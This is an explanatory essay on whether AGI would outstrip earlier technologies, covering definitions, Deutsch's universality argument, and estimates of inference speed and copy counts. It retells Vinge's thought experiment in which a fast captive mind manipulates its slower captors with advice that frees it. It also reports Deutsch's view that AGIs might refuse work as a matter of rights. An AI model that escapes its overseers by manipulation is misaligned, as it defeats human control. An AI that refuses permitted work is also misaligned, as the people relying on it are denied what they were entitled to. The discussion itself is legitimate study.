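# Would artificial general intelligence change the world more than any earlier technology?

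## What would it mean for AGI to dwarf other technologies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Several of the largest AI companies want to build one within the next decade, and people who take that prospect seriously disagree about how much it would change the world. Some expect it to bring more change than steam, electricity or computing did, because an AGI could run faster than a brain and in as many copies as the available computers could hold. Others expect effects comparable to those of earlier technologies, because they see an AGI as one more mind among billions, or as one more useful technology that would take decades to spread through the economy.

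The larger estimate reached mainstream economics on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement. They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories, while Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) counts fifteen. Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

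According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and the list grew to nearly 2,000 names within two days. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed, though Silicon Canals stressed that they did so as individuals and that no company signed.

The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of "transformative AI" and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people. They name no law, budget or agency, and they do not ask anyone to slow the technology down. They qualify every forecast with "may" or "could" but call for action unconditionally, and John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, criticised that mismatch. As Axios reported, he objected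 that policymakers were to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a laureate who signed, answered that by pursuing AGI, companies are already choosing a direction, towards displacing people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first.

Signing the text also does not commit anyone to the large forecast. Acemoglu told the Washington Post's Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that he could see AI doing 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years. He called that "a lot", and it would be, but it is hard to read as a second and bigger industrial revolution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and did not sign, goes much further than the text. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's ...* quotes him describing AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution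 at 10 times the speed". People with such different forecasts could sign the text, or broadly agree with it, partly because it leaves two matters open. It does not use the term AGI, so a reader cannot tell how capable an AI it refers to, and it does not specify the measure by which the transformation would be larger.

### What counts as AGI, and what lies above it

Definitions of AGI differ so much that the choice of definition can settle the argument. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. Both definitions come close to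 including large economic consequences, so there is little left to find out by asking whether AGI would have them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the term to the individual mind, defining AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests AI systems with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The target is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so a system could reach 100 per cent and still lack the specialist know-how of a tax lawyer or a toolmaker.

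This human-level sense is the useful one for the dispute because it leaves the consequences open. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so "general" would be the wrong word for a machine that equals it. That seems a fair objection to the word, but the human level can still serve as a point on a scale, even if nothing at that point deserves to be called general.

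Superintelligence is well above AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the usage, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. President Trump, as Common Dreams noted, uses the word more loosely for AI in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Google DeepMind team, places AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

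Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take, and most of the dispute about AGI turns on them.

- Speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, "but much faster", in the wording that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. An example would be a simulated human brain running a thousand times faster than the original, which would get through a year of thought in about nine hours.
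- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips any existing system. Universities and companies are weak versions of it. A strong one might be a million copies of a good programmer, each checking a different part of the world's software and pooling what they find.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. The usual illustration is the distance between people and other animals: no chimpanzee will follow a proof in geometry, however long it has and however many others help.

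*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives a more everyday example. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide also explains why speed and number are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding people helps when a task can be split into parts, but communicating takes effort. Bostrom thought these differences would fade over time, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

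A single AGI running at human speed is none of these three forms of superintelligence. But its owner could turn it into a speed or collective superintelligence by adding hardware, if the software allows it, without anyone having to discover how to make it think better. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that since an AGI could achieve all three forms, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and a sudden takeoff follows "from definitions". This goes too far, because how fast an AGI would run, how many copies there would be and whether they would work well together depend on chips, electricity and organisation, not on definitions.

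### The industrial revolution as a yardstick

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because each spread to most of the economy and prompted a long series of further inventions. To say that AGI would dwarf them can mean that it would raise the growth rate by more, leave less time to adapt, or permanently change who holds power. The 2026 signatories chose the industrial revolution for comparison, and its effects look different by each of these measures.

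Growth during the industrial revolution was surprisingly slow. In Britain, where it began, trend growth of output per person was about 0.3 per cent a year in the eighteenth century and peaked at about 1.25 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Income per person takes some 230 years to double at the lower rate and about 55 at the higher one. Productivity growth looks slower still in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of England from 1250 to 1870, which puts it at 2 per cent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 per cent per decade between 1810 and 1860. The industrial revolution was momentous because growth, once it had sped up, did not stop. World output has lately grown by around 3 per cent a year, including population growth, so the modern economy already outpaces the industrial revolution, and a slightly higher rate would not be remarkable. The strong claim about AGI concerns explosive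 growth, often set at 30 per cent a year or more, at which output doubles in under three years. Economists' growth models differ on whether automated thinking could produce that.

The most worrying difference between AGI and earlier technologies is how little time people might have to adapt. Historians usually date the industrial revolution from 1760 to 1830, and steam made its main contribution to productivity only after that. Seventy years is long enough for a weaver's grandchildren to grow up and enter other trades, but the adjustment was still poor. Between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by about 12 per cent, a lag that economic historians call Engels' pause. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the lag to rapid population growth, so machines may not have been the only cause. Korinek warns in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that earlier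 technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that AI "may give us only a few years". At Hassabis's tenfold speed, the seventy years would shrink to seven, which is well within a single career.

Power is the hardest of these to measure. One rough indicator is how income was divided. The share of profits in British national income rose from about 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, while the share of landowners' rents fell and that of labour hardly changed. Factory owners gained on the landed class, and the change lasted. But they still needed workers, and in the later nineteenth century wages began to rise along with output. Workers whom a factory needs can strike or leave for a better offer. An AGI that did the same work for less would weaken that bargaining power, which is why some people fear a change that later generations could not undo.

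They differ over whose power to fear. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI systems. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in the same Common Dreams report, denied that any superintelligence is coming and saw the danger in the people who control the software. Agrawal holds that AI could raise living standards broadly or concentrate wealth severely, depending on how people rebuild their political and economic institutions.

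A technology can score high on one of these measures and low on the others. Nuclear weapons changed relations between states within a few years but had little effect on economic growth. Smartphones reached most adults in rich countries in about a decade without transforming economic output or government. So nobody can check a prediction that AGI will be "bigger than electricity" until the forecaster says which measure they mean.

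### Three views, and what each depends on

People who expect the most from AGI think it matters because it is software. Raising and training a physicist takes about 25 years, and the next one takes just as long. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned, start and stop copies as needed, and speed up their thinking with more hardware. So even if the first AGI were no cleverer than an ordinary graduate, the amount of intelligence in the world (the number of minds at work, times their speed, adjusted for how well each one thinks) could still rise steeply. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this would look like a single jump on the day AGI arrives. They think it would be more like a series of upheavals, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another. All of this assumes that the main limit on progress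 is a shortage of cognitive labour, meaning work done by thinking. If progress is mostly limited by something else, such as the length of clinical trials, a million extra minds would speed it up much less.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, so an AGI would be another person and not a higher kind of thinker. On that account, the arrival of AGIs would resemble the arrival of more people, with the benefits and quarrels that more people bring. *Human ≠ AGI* rejects his premise, holding that humans have only a subset of the capabilities an AGI would have. If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible. AGIs could still be faster or more numerous than humans, but we cannot tell from his premise alone how much that would matter.

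The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, a position that requires no theory of the mind. Genewein and colleagues, who treat it as a serious alternative to their own scenarios, describe it as the possibility that AGI has profound effects, but none larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a pace to which societies can adjust. The position rests mainly on the claim that diffusion, the spread of an invention into everyday use by firms, professions and institutions, is slow. A hospital or a court changes its procedures slowly however good the new tool is. Acemoglu's figure of 10 per cent in ten years would be consistent with this view, even though he signed the statement.

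These positions are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. One is about the supply of thinking, one about the kind of thinking, and one about the people who would have to put it to use. Someone could consistently believe that machine minds will be no deeper than ours, that there will be an enormous number of them, and that most of the economy will take decades to absorb what they produce. Growth might then stay close to its old rate for a long time. Power could shift sooner, because a single company or government with millions of AGIs at work would not need to wait for everyone else to adopt them.

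## Is an AGI just another mind like ours?

More than eight billion human minds already exist, and roughly 130 million more are born each year. People don't expect any single birth to transform the economy. If an AGI is a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, switching one on should have about the same effect as adding one such adult to the world, and switching on a thousand should have about the same effect as adding the staff of a mid-sized university.

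This counting argument is stronger than it first looks, because even large increases in population have had unspectacular effects. World population doubled between the mid-1970s and 2022, and the number of graduates rose much faster, yet world economic growth did not speed up. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) grants that a larger population helps progress but thinks numbers have never been the biggest factor, and he compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. He also points out that for hundreds of thousands of years people with minds capable of invention invented almost nothing, which he blames on cultures that trained every child never to deviate.

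But the counting argument works only if AGI arrives as one mind, at about the cost and speed of a person. That could happen if the first AGI needed a whole data centre to think at a human pace, since its owner would then run very few copies. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered an artificial mind that was slow because it ran on hardware weaker than a brain, but he thought this far-fetched. He expected the software to be the hard part, so by the time somebody got it right, the available hardware would be much more powerful than a brain.

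The number of AGIs could also grow much faster than the number of people can. AISafety.info, a website that introduces the public to AI risk, calculates that if effective computing power grew tenfold every year, it would go from what one human brain uses to what all human brains use in a decade, because ten tenfold increases multiply it by ten billion. With growth like that, it would hardly matter that there was only one AGI at first. But the growth rate is an assumption, and more computing power means more minds only once someone has a program that can think as well as a person while using no more computing power than a brain.

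Deutsch replies that copying is expensive for an AGI, since it would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware. That is true of an AGI that owns itself and pays its own bills. But a company that owned the hardware would run another copy whenever the work was worth more than the cost of the chips and electricity. Deutsch himself wrote in *Creative Blocks* (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012) that an AGI can be copied "at the touch of a button". He asked what would happen if a rogue programmer created billions of AGIs, and whether they would all get the vote, which would be a much bigger problem for a country than one new citizen.

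### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

Deutsch's main argument, which does not depend on counting, is that people can already understand anything that can be understood, so an AGI could differ from us only in speed and memory, and people could add to their own. Some steps in the argument are less secure than others.

Deutsch argues from physics that a general-purpose computer, given the right program and enough time and memory, can emulate whatever a physical object does, as accurately as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do what a brain does, and AGI must be possible. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes his claim that this universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. *Why no AGI?* (2015), on the blog Conscious Entities, argued more simply that if a brain can do it, it seems natural that a machine could.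 The philosopher John Searle objects that calling the mind a program is only a metaphor, like earlier comparisons with steam engines. But anyone asking what AGI would do to the world has already granted that it is possible.

Deutsch then applies the same idea to people. A human brain is also a universal computer, so it can run any program a machine can, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. If all thinking is computation, it seems to follow that people can think anything an AGI can.

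Several commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, object that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. One says he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write down, if he had an endless notebook and endless time. He says this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another imagines explaining to himself as a small child how group theory relates to semiconductors. He says the child could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea why.

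This objection seems right, and Deutsch has supplied some of the best evidence for it. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guessed that an ape could have a human intellect if someone transferred the program of a human mind into its brain by intricate changes to its neurons. On that view, apes already have good enough hardware, yet they do not understand quantum theory. People's reach must therefore come from the program rather than from the universality of the hardware.

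Deutsch agrees that the program matters, and thinks the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. He calls gaining it a "jump to universality". Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* give Deutsch's example of numerals. Older systems had a symbol of highest value, and adding a new symbol only raised the limit, whereas ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. Deutsch thinks people have made a similar jump in their ability to explain things, that apes have not, and that there is no higher level of this ability to reach.

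This is the most contested step. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If we lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. But he leaves out the possibility that something could be explicable to a mind of a different design and not to ours, just as quantum theory is explicable although no chimpanzee can grasp it. Deutsch would say that we have made the jump to universal explanation and chimpanzees have not, but Rees doubts that our jump took us that far. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a commenter's point that people cannot check this by looking for a thought they are unable to think.

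Deutsch is more cautious about this in some places than in others. In the chapter on artificial creativity, he says his "guess" is that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and allows that there may be other levels of universality. In the last chapter, he writes that the universality of human minds "rules out" superhuman minds.

Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people lack the software. They have grown up with other interests and ideas, he said, and could learn if they came to want it enough. Patel countered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might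 be responding unknowingly to some trait that the twins share and researchers have not measured. That is possible, but he could not name the trait, and Patel's explanation, that people's brains differ, is simpler.

Deutsch may be right about this, but people differ enormously in what they achieve. In his essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. An AGI equal to such a person would contribute much more than an average person, and its owner could run more than one copy.

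Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. An AGI would run on computer chips from its first day, but nobody yet knows how to connect a brain to a chip so that the person understands a physics paper in a second. Current aids speed up only parts of our thinking. For example, a calculator does arithmetic instantly, but the person still thinks about the answer at the usual pace. Deutsch expects add-ons for the brain eventually but gives no date. If they came thirty years after AGI, people and machines might be very unequal during that time, even if they eventually became equals.

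### An equal that thinks faster

Deutsch's argument, if correct, limits what an AGI could understand but not how quickly it could understand it. Deutsch acknowledges this in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Replying to Vinge, he writes that there can be no superhuman mind as such, but that further automation can let the human kind of thinking run faster and with more working memory. He still concludes that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

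The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects that conclusion. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) argues that if being a universal explainer were enough to protect humanity from an army of robots, it would also be enough to stop him losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. An anonymous commenter protested that Deutsch had never claimed any such protection. That is fair, since Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But the chess example still counts against equality in every important sense. Häggström could presumably understand Carlsen's moves if someone explained them after the game, but he would lose because Carlsen finds them while the clock is running. Working something out first is also an advantage in wars and patent races.

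Some who share Deutsch's view accept that a fast enough AGI could do the work of many people. The commenter quotes one of them as writing that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. The writer was arguing against superintelligence, and the comparison does make an AGI sound less godlike. But a laboratory that could add the rough equivalent of a thousand researchers by buying a bigger computer would have good reason to do so, and so would its competitors.

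Deutsch also expects less from AGIs because they might refuse the work. He predicts that super-fast AIs will never scan billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they will not want to do it any more than people do. He considers an AGI a person with a person's rights, so forcing it to serve would be slavery. If he is right, a billion AGIs would not amount to a billion willing workers. Häggström doubts that giving an AGI goals would enslave it, since parents also try to pass on their values and nobody calls a well-raised child a slave.

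How much the refusal matters depends on what counts as an AGI. Deutsch considers choosing one's own problems part of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would find it convincing evidence if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. A system could do the work of accountants and programmers without choosing its own problems. Deutsch would not call such a system a person and would have no reason to expect it to refuse.

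Deutsch's view of minds settles little about the economy. The newsletter The Deep Dish, for example, restated his position in 2025. Its author calls superintelligence "an incoherent concept" and thinks language models lack creativity in Deutsch's sense, though he admits that his faith in Deutsch has been wavering. He still expects a great wave of automation, with a rough transition for the people whose work it replaces.

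### Vinge's fast dog

In 1993, Vinge had already distinguished thinking faster from thinking more deeply. His "weak superhumanity" is close to what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being such a mind, confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each of the captors' days would give the mind about 2,700 years to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Vinge had little doubt that it would succeed, although he thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

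"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought it would not, unless someone also rewired the dog. Speed alone does not give a mind new abilities. Vinge believed that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the distant future, while Deutsch denies that it is possible. They do not disagree about the weak kind, which is enough for the captive to escape.

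The value of speed therefore depends on how much a mind is already able to explain. This makes Deutsch's view hard to use as a reason to play AGI down. If he is right that people can in principle explain anything explicable, a fast human-like mind could do the same, and extra speed would bring every solution sooner. If he is wrong and our minds do have a limit, a fast copy of one would reach that limit sooner and then gain nothing more from speed, but his argument against minds better than ours would also fail.

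A speed-up can lead to further speed-ups even if the AIs get no smarter. The philosopher Chalmers (2016) describes a "speed explosion" in which human-level AIs design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. This would continue only as long as the same amount of design work kept producing the same gain in speed.

Deutsch's account of prehistory is a better reason for caution than his claim of universality. If whole societies of capable minds could go for thousands of generations without inventing much, a fast mind could also spend its extra centuries repeating the same ideas. Vinge's captive, alone in the house for 2,700 years, might do just that. Speed would help AGIs more if they could criticise one another's ideas and test them against the world, though testing takes time too.

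The view that an AGI would be just another mind like ours is therefore right about one kind of AGI. A machine that thought as well as a person, at the same speed and for the same wage, and that nobody could copy in quantity, would add about as much as one more human worker. A mind no better than ours would matter greatly only if it ran much faster, existed in great numbers, or were cheap enough to do all the thinking that nobody can now afford.

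## How fast, and in what numbers, could human-level AI run?

People who expect a very fast AGI usually argue from hardware speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second. Transistors, the switches on a computer chip, turn on and off billions of times a second, and signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The hardware is more than a million times faster on both measures. At a million times human speed, an AGI would get through a year of thought in about half a minute.

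A single thought takes many operations, so we can't infer the speed of a mind from the speed of a transistor alone. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allows for this by supposing that reproducing one firing of a neuron takes a thousand transistor operations, each of which has to wait for the one before. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then complete a million such sequences per second, compared with the notes' figure of a hundred firings per second for the fastest neurons. The machine would still be 10,000 times faster. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the waiting time, and most of the computation in a brain is of that kind.

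The notes offer this as a rough guide to what is physically possible, and it seems reasonable for that purpose, but we can learn little from it about the AI that companies know how to build. Language models run on chips that do arithmetic, not on circuits wired to behave like neurons. They generate text one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, calculate with them and pass the results to one another. With a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, this takes about seven thousandths of a second under good conditions, long enough for a transistor to switch millions of times.

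### How fast current models run

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what limits the speed of inference, which means running a trained model as opposed to training it. Erdil was then at Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In his simplest case, the model runs on one chip and the texts are short. The time per token is then the longer of these two:

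- time to read the parameters = pN / B
- time to do the arithmetic = 2Nb / C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second. C is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b is the number of requests it handles together.

Nvidia's H100 chip can read up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters. It has to read the whole model for each token and finish that token before starting the next, so it can write at most 47 tokens a second for any one user.

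Splitting the model across several chips makes it faster, because each chip then reads only its share of the model. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer. A model with eighty layers therefore needs about 320 of these exchanges for each token, and Erdil puts the time to start one at about seven millionths of a second. Even if the data travelled instantly, this startup time alone would keep the model below about 460 tokens a second. Adding chips also slows each exchange, because more chips have to take part. Beyond a certain number, adding more slows the whole model, so buying more chips of the same type can't raise its speed past a limit.

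Larger models have lower top speeds. Erdil's simpler calculation gives at most 966 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 234 for the version with 70 billion, and 56 for GPT-4, if outside analysts are right about its design. Speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger runs about a tenth as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this pattern well, at 4 milliseconds a token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion.

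Engineers have found ways around part of the problem. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of the largest Llama 3.1 model at about the same cost per token, and he estimates that DeepSeek-V3 could reach at most 215 tokens a second with it. Companies such as Groq also make chips that keep the model in faster memory, though each chip holds very little of it. Erdil's limits apply to Nvidia's chips, so other designs may be faster.

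Commercial services were close to these limits. In 2024 the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran the small Llama 3 at about 400 tokens a second, for 20 cents per million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version ran at about 150 tokens a second, for 90 cents per million.

A model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, some thirty times the speed of ordinary speech. We don't know how many tokens it would take to match a given amount of human thinking, so we can't conclude that the model thinks thirty times faster than a person. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, the researcher Davidson considered the possibility that an early AGI might need a thousand tokens to match one second of human work. At 100 tokens a second, that would take ten seconds, making the AGI ten times slower than a person. The same hardware could therefore run an AGI much faster or much slower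 than a person, depending on how much each token achieves.

Claims about fast AIs are hard to assess. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Patel as saying that systems matching people in every kind of thinking are a couple of years away, and that they will be "thinking much faster". "Much" could plausibly mean ten times, if a model writes 100 tokens a second and a person thinks at the equivalent of 10. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, three times the speed of speech, so it is a fairly generous estimate of human thinking. But it is still an assumption, so the tenfold figure is not a measurement.

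### Finished tasks

Comparing how long people and AIs take to finish the same work is more informative. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million reward, and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve this one.

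Speed alone can hardly explain that. A single stream of thought running for 88 hours at ten times human speed would do 880 hours of human work, or 22 ordinary working weeks. Good mathematicians had spent far longer on the problem. So the AI must have had other advantages, such as many attempts running at once, a wider knowledge of the literature or better ideas. Patel stresses persistence and an ability to connect results from neighbouring fields. We therefore can't infer how fast the AI was thinking from the 88 hours it took to find the answer.

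In a more ordinary case from software, one engineer used about fifty AI workflows to port Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. Porting means rewriting existing software for a different language or system. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, which is more than any programmer could type, let alone check.

How much of this was due to speed depends on how the workflows ran, which the number of days doesn't show. If all fifty ran side by side throughout, each produced about 970 lines a day. A good programmer translating existing code could match that pace, though it is fast, so most of the gain came from running fifty workflows at once. If they ran one after another, each produced more than 10,000 lines in about five hours, far more than any person could.

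At roughly ten tokens a line, 970 lines are about 9,700 tokens, which a model running at 100 tokens a second could write in under two minutes. Nearly all of a workflow's day would have gone on other things, such as reading the old code, running tests, fixing mistakes, discarding failed versions or waiting. Doubling the model's writing speed would shorten only some of these.

Porting is also unusually easy to do in parallel, because the old program already shows what the new one should do and different workflows can port different files. Designing Bun from scratch would have involved more decisions that depended on earlier ones, so fifty workflows would probably have helped less.

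### More copies or faster ones

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running its AI faster and running more copies of it. Erdil's formula shows why running more copies is usually easier. Once a chip has read a parameter from memory, it can use that parameter for many requests. On an H100, about 300 requests can share each reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, adding a request doesn't slow the others.

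A chip running the 70-billion-parameter model at 47 tokens a second for one user could therefore, in theory, write at the same speed for each of 300 users, or about 14,000 tokens a second in all. Running only one copy would leave more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Real services produce fewer tokens because longer texts take up memory and chips have to exchange data, but serving many users at once still makes better use of each chip.

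Running an AI at top speed gives up most of that efficiency. In Erdil's fuller model, 54 H100s can run DeepSeek-V3 for 247 requests at once, at 116 tokens a second each. Reaching its top speed of 215 tokens a second takes 14 chips for a single request, so the same 54 chips could handle only three requests. Each request would run less than twice as fast, while total output would drop from nearly 29,000 tokens a second to 645. An owner could choose a speed in between, but the last gains in speed greatly reduce total output.

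Some customers will pay for speed. To match the speeds that services offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value each token about eight times as much when tokens arrive twice as fast. A programmer would rather pay more than wait for an answer. A laboratory with thousands of separate experiments to plan might prefer more streams running in parallel, while one with a single long proof to finish might pay for a faster stream.

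New generations of chips have so far done more to increase the number of copies of a model that can run at once than the speed of each copy. In Erdil's calculations, the top speed of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rises by about 45%, from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, to 152 on the H100, released in 2022. The number of chips needed to reach top speed falls from 102 to 24. If this pattern holds, a company with a human-level AI would probably get a collective superintelligence sooner than a speed superintelligence.

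Better software could make later AGI run faster than the first. If researchers got the same ability from a quarter of the parameters, the square-root rule implies that the model would run about twice as fast, and the same chips could also run more copies. Distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a larger one, can help reduce the number of parameters needed for a given ability.

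### How many copies could there be?

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained an AGI would therefore already own enough chips to run a great many copies, and could estimate how many from the size of the training run. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose training takes 10²⁷ operations spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, a token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so the same chips could produce about 58 million tokens a second.

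If one human-level worker needs 10 tokens a second, 58 million tokens a second is enough for 5.8 million workers, about the population of Denmark in 2020. If each works ten times as fast, at 100 tokens a second, it is enough for 580,000. The amount of intelligence is the same in both cases if speed and number trade off evenly, but Erdil's results suggest they would not.

The answer changes enormously with the assumptions.

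| Change to the example | Workers at human speed |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.8 million |
| The training run is ten times smaller | 580,000 |
| The model uses a tenth as many parameters per token | 58 million |
| The chips are a fifth as efficient at running copies as at training | 1.2 million |
| A second of human work takes 1,000 tokens, not 10 | 58,000 |
| Both of the last two changes | 12,000 |

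But working hours raise the estimate. A program can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so the original 5.8 million would work as many hours as about 24 million full-time employees.

The reduction for efficiency is realistic. In one of Erdil's setups, eight H100s run the largest Llama 3.1 model for 58 requests at 61 tokens a second each. The chips do less than a fifth of the useful arithmetic their advertised rate would allow, because they spend so much time fetching and exchanging data. Training uses chips more efficiently because engineers can process huge batches of text without anyone waiting for the next word.

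Long texts make the shortfall worse because the chips have to read stored information about all the text so far to write each new token. An AI worker with a month of correspondence and code in its context would need much more memory traffic than a chatbot answering a short question. Copies also sit idle while they wait for a test to finish or a person to reply, and the company will want some of its chips back to train the next model.

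The version with 580,000 fast workers also requires 100 tokens a second, which the owner could not reach on H100s at any price. Starting from 400 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the square-root rule gives only about 36 for a model that uses a trillion, and speculative decoding might double that. The owner would need different chips or a leaner model. With this hardware, millions of workers at human speed are much more plausible than hundreds of thousands at ten times that speed.

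Published estimates use much the same method. In his own 2023 example, Davidson calculated that the chips used for training could run 40 million steps a second, with each step roughly equal to one token. He compared this with the hundreds of people then advancing the most capable systems at the AI companies. He also applied his thousandfold discount. If one second of expert work takes a thousand steps, 40 million steps a second are equivalent to 40,000 experts, still a hundred times the staff he had in mind. He expected the discount to shrink as models improved, until a few steps matched a second of an expert's thought.

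Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a larger figure in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the equivalent of 100 million people. Divided among that many workers, the example's 58 million tokens a second would give each about 0.6, or 26 words a minute, which is slower than most office workers type. That rate could be enough if people do only a little useful thinking per second. Otherwise, his figure requires about seventeen times as much computing power as the example, or a model that needs about one-seventeenth as much for the same work.

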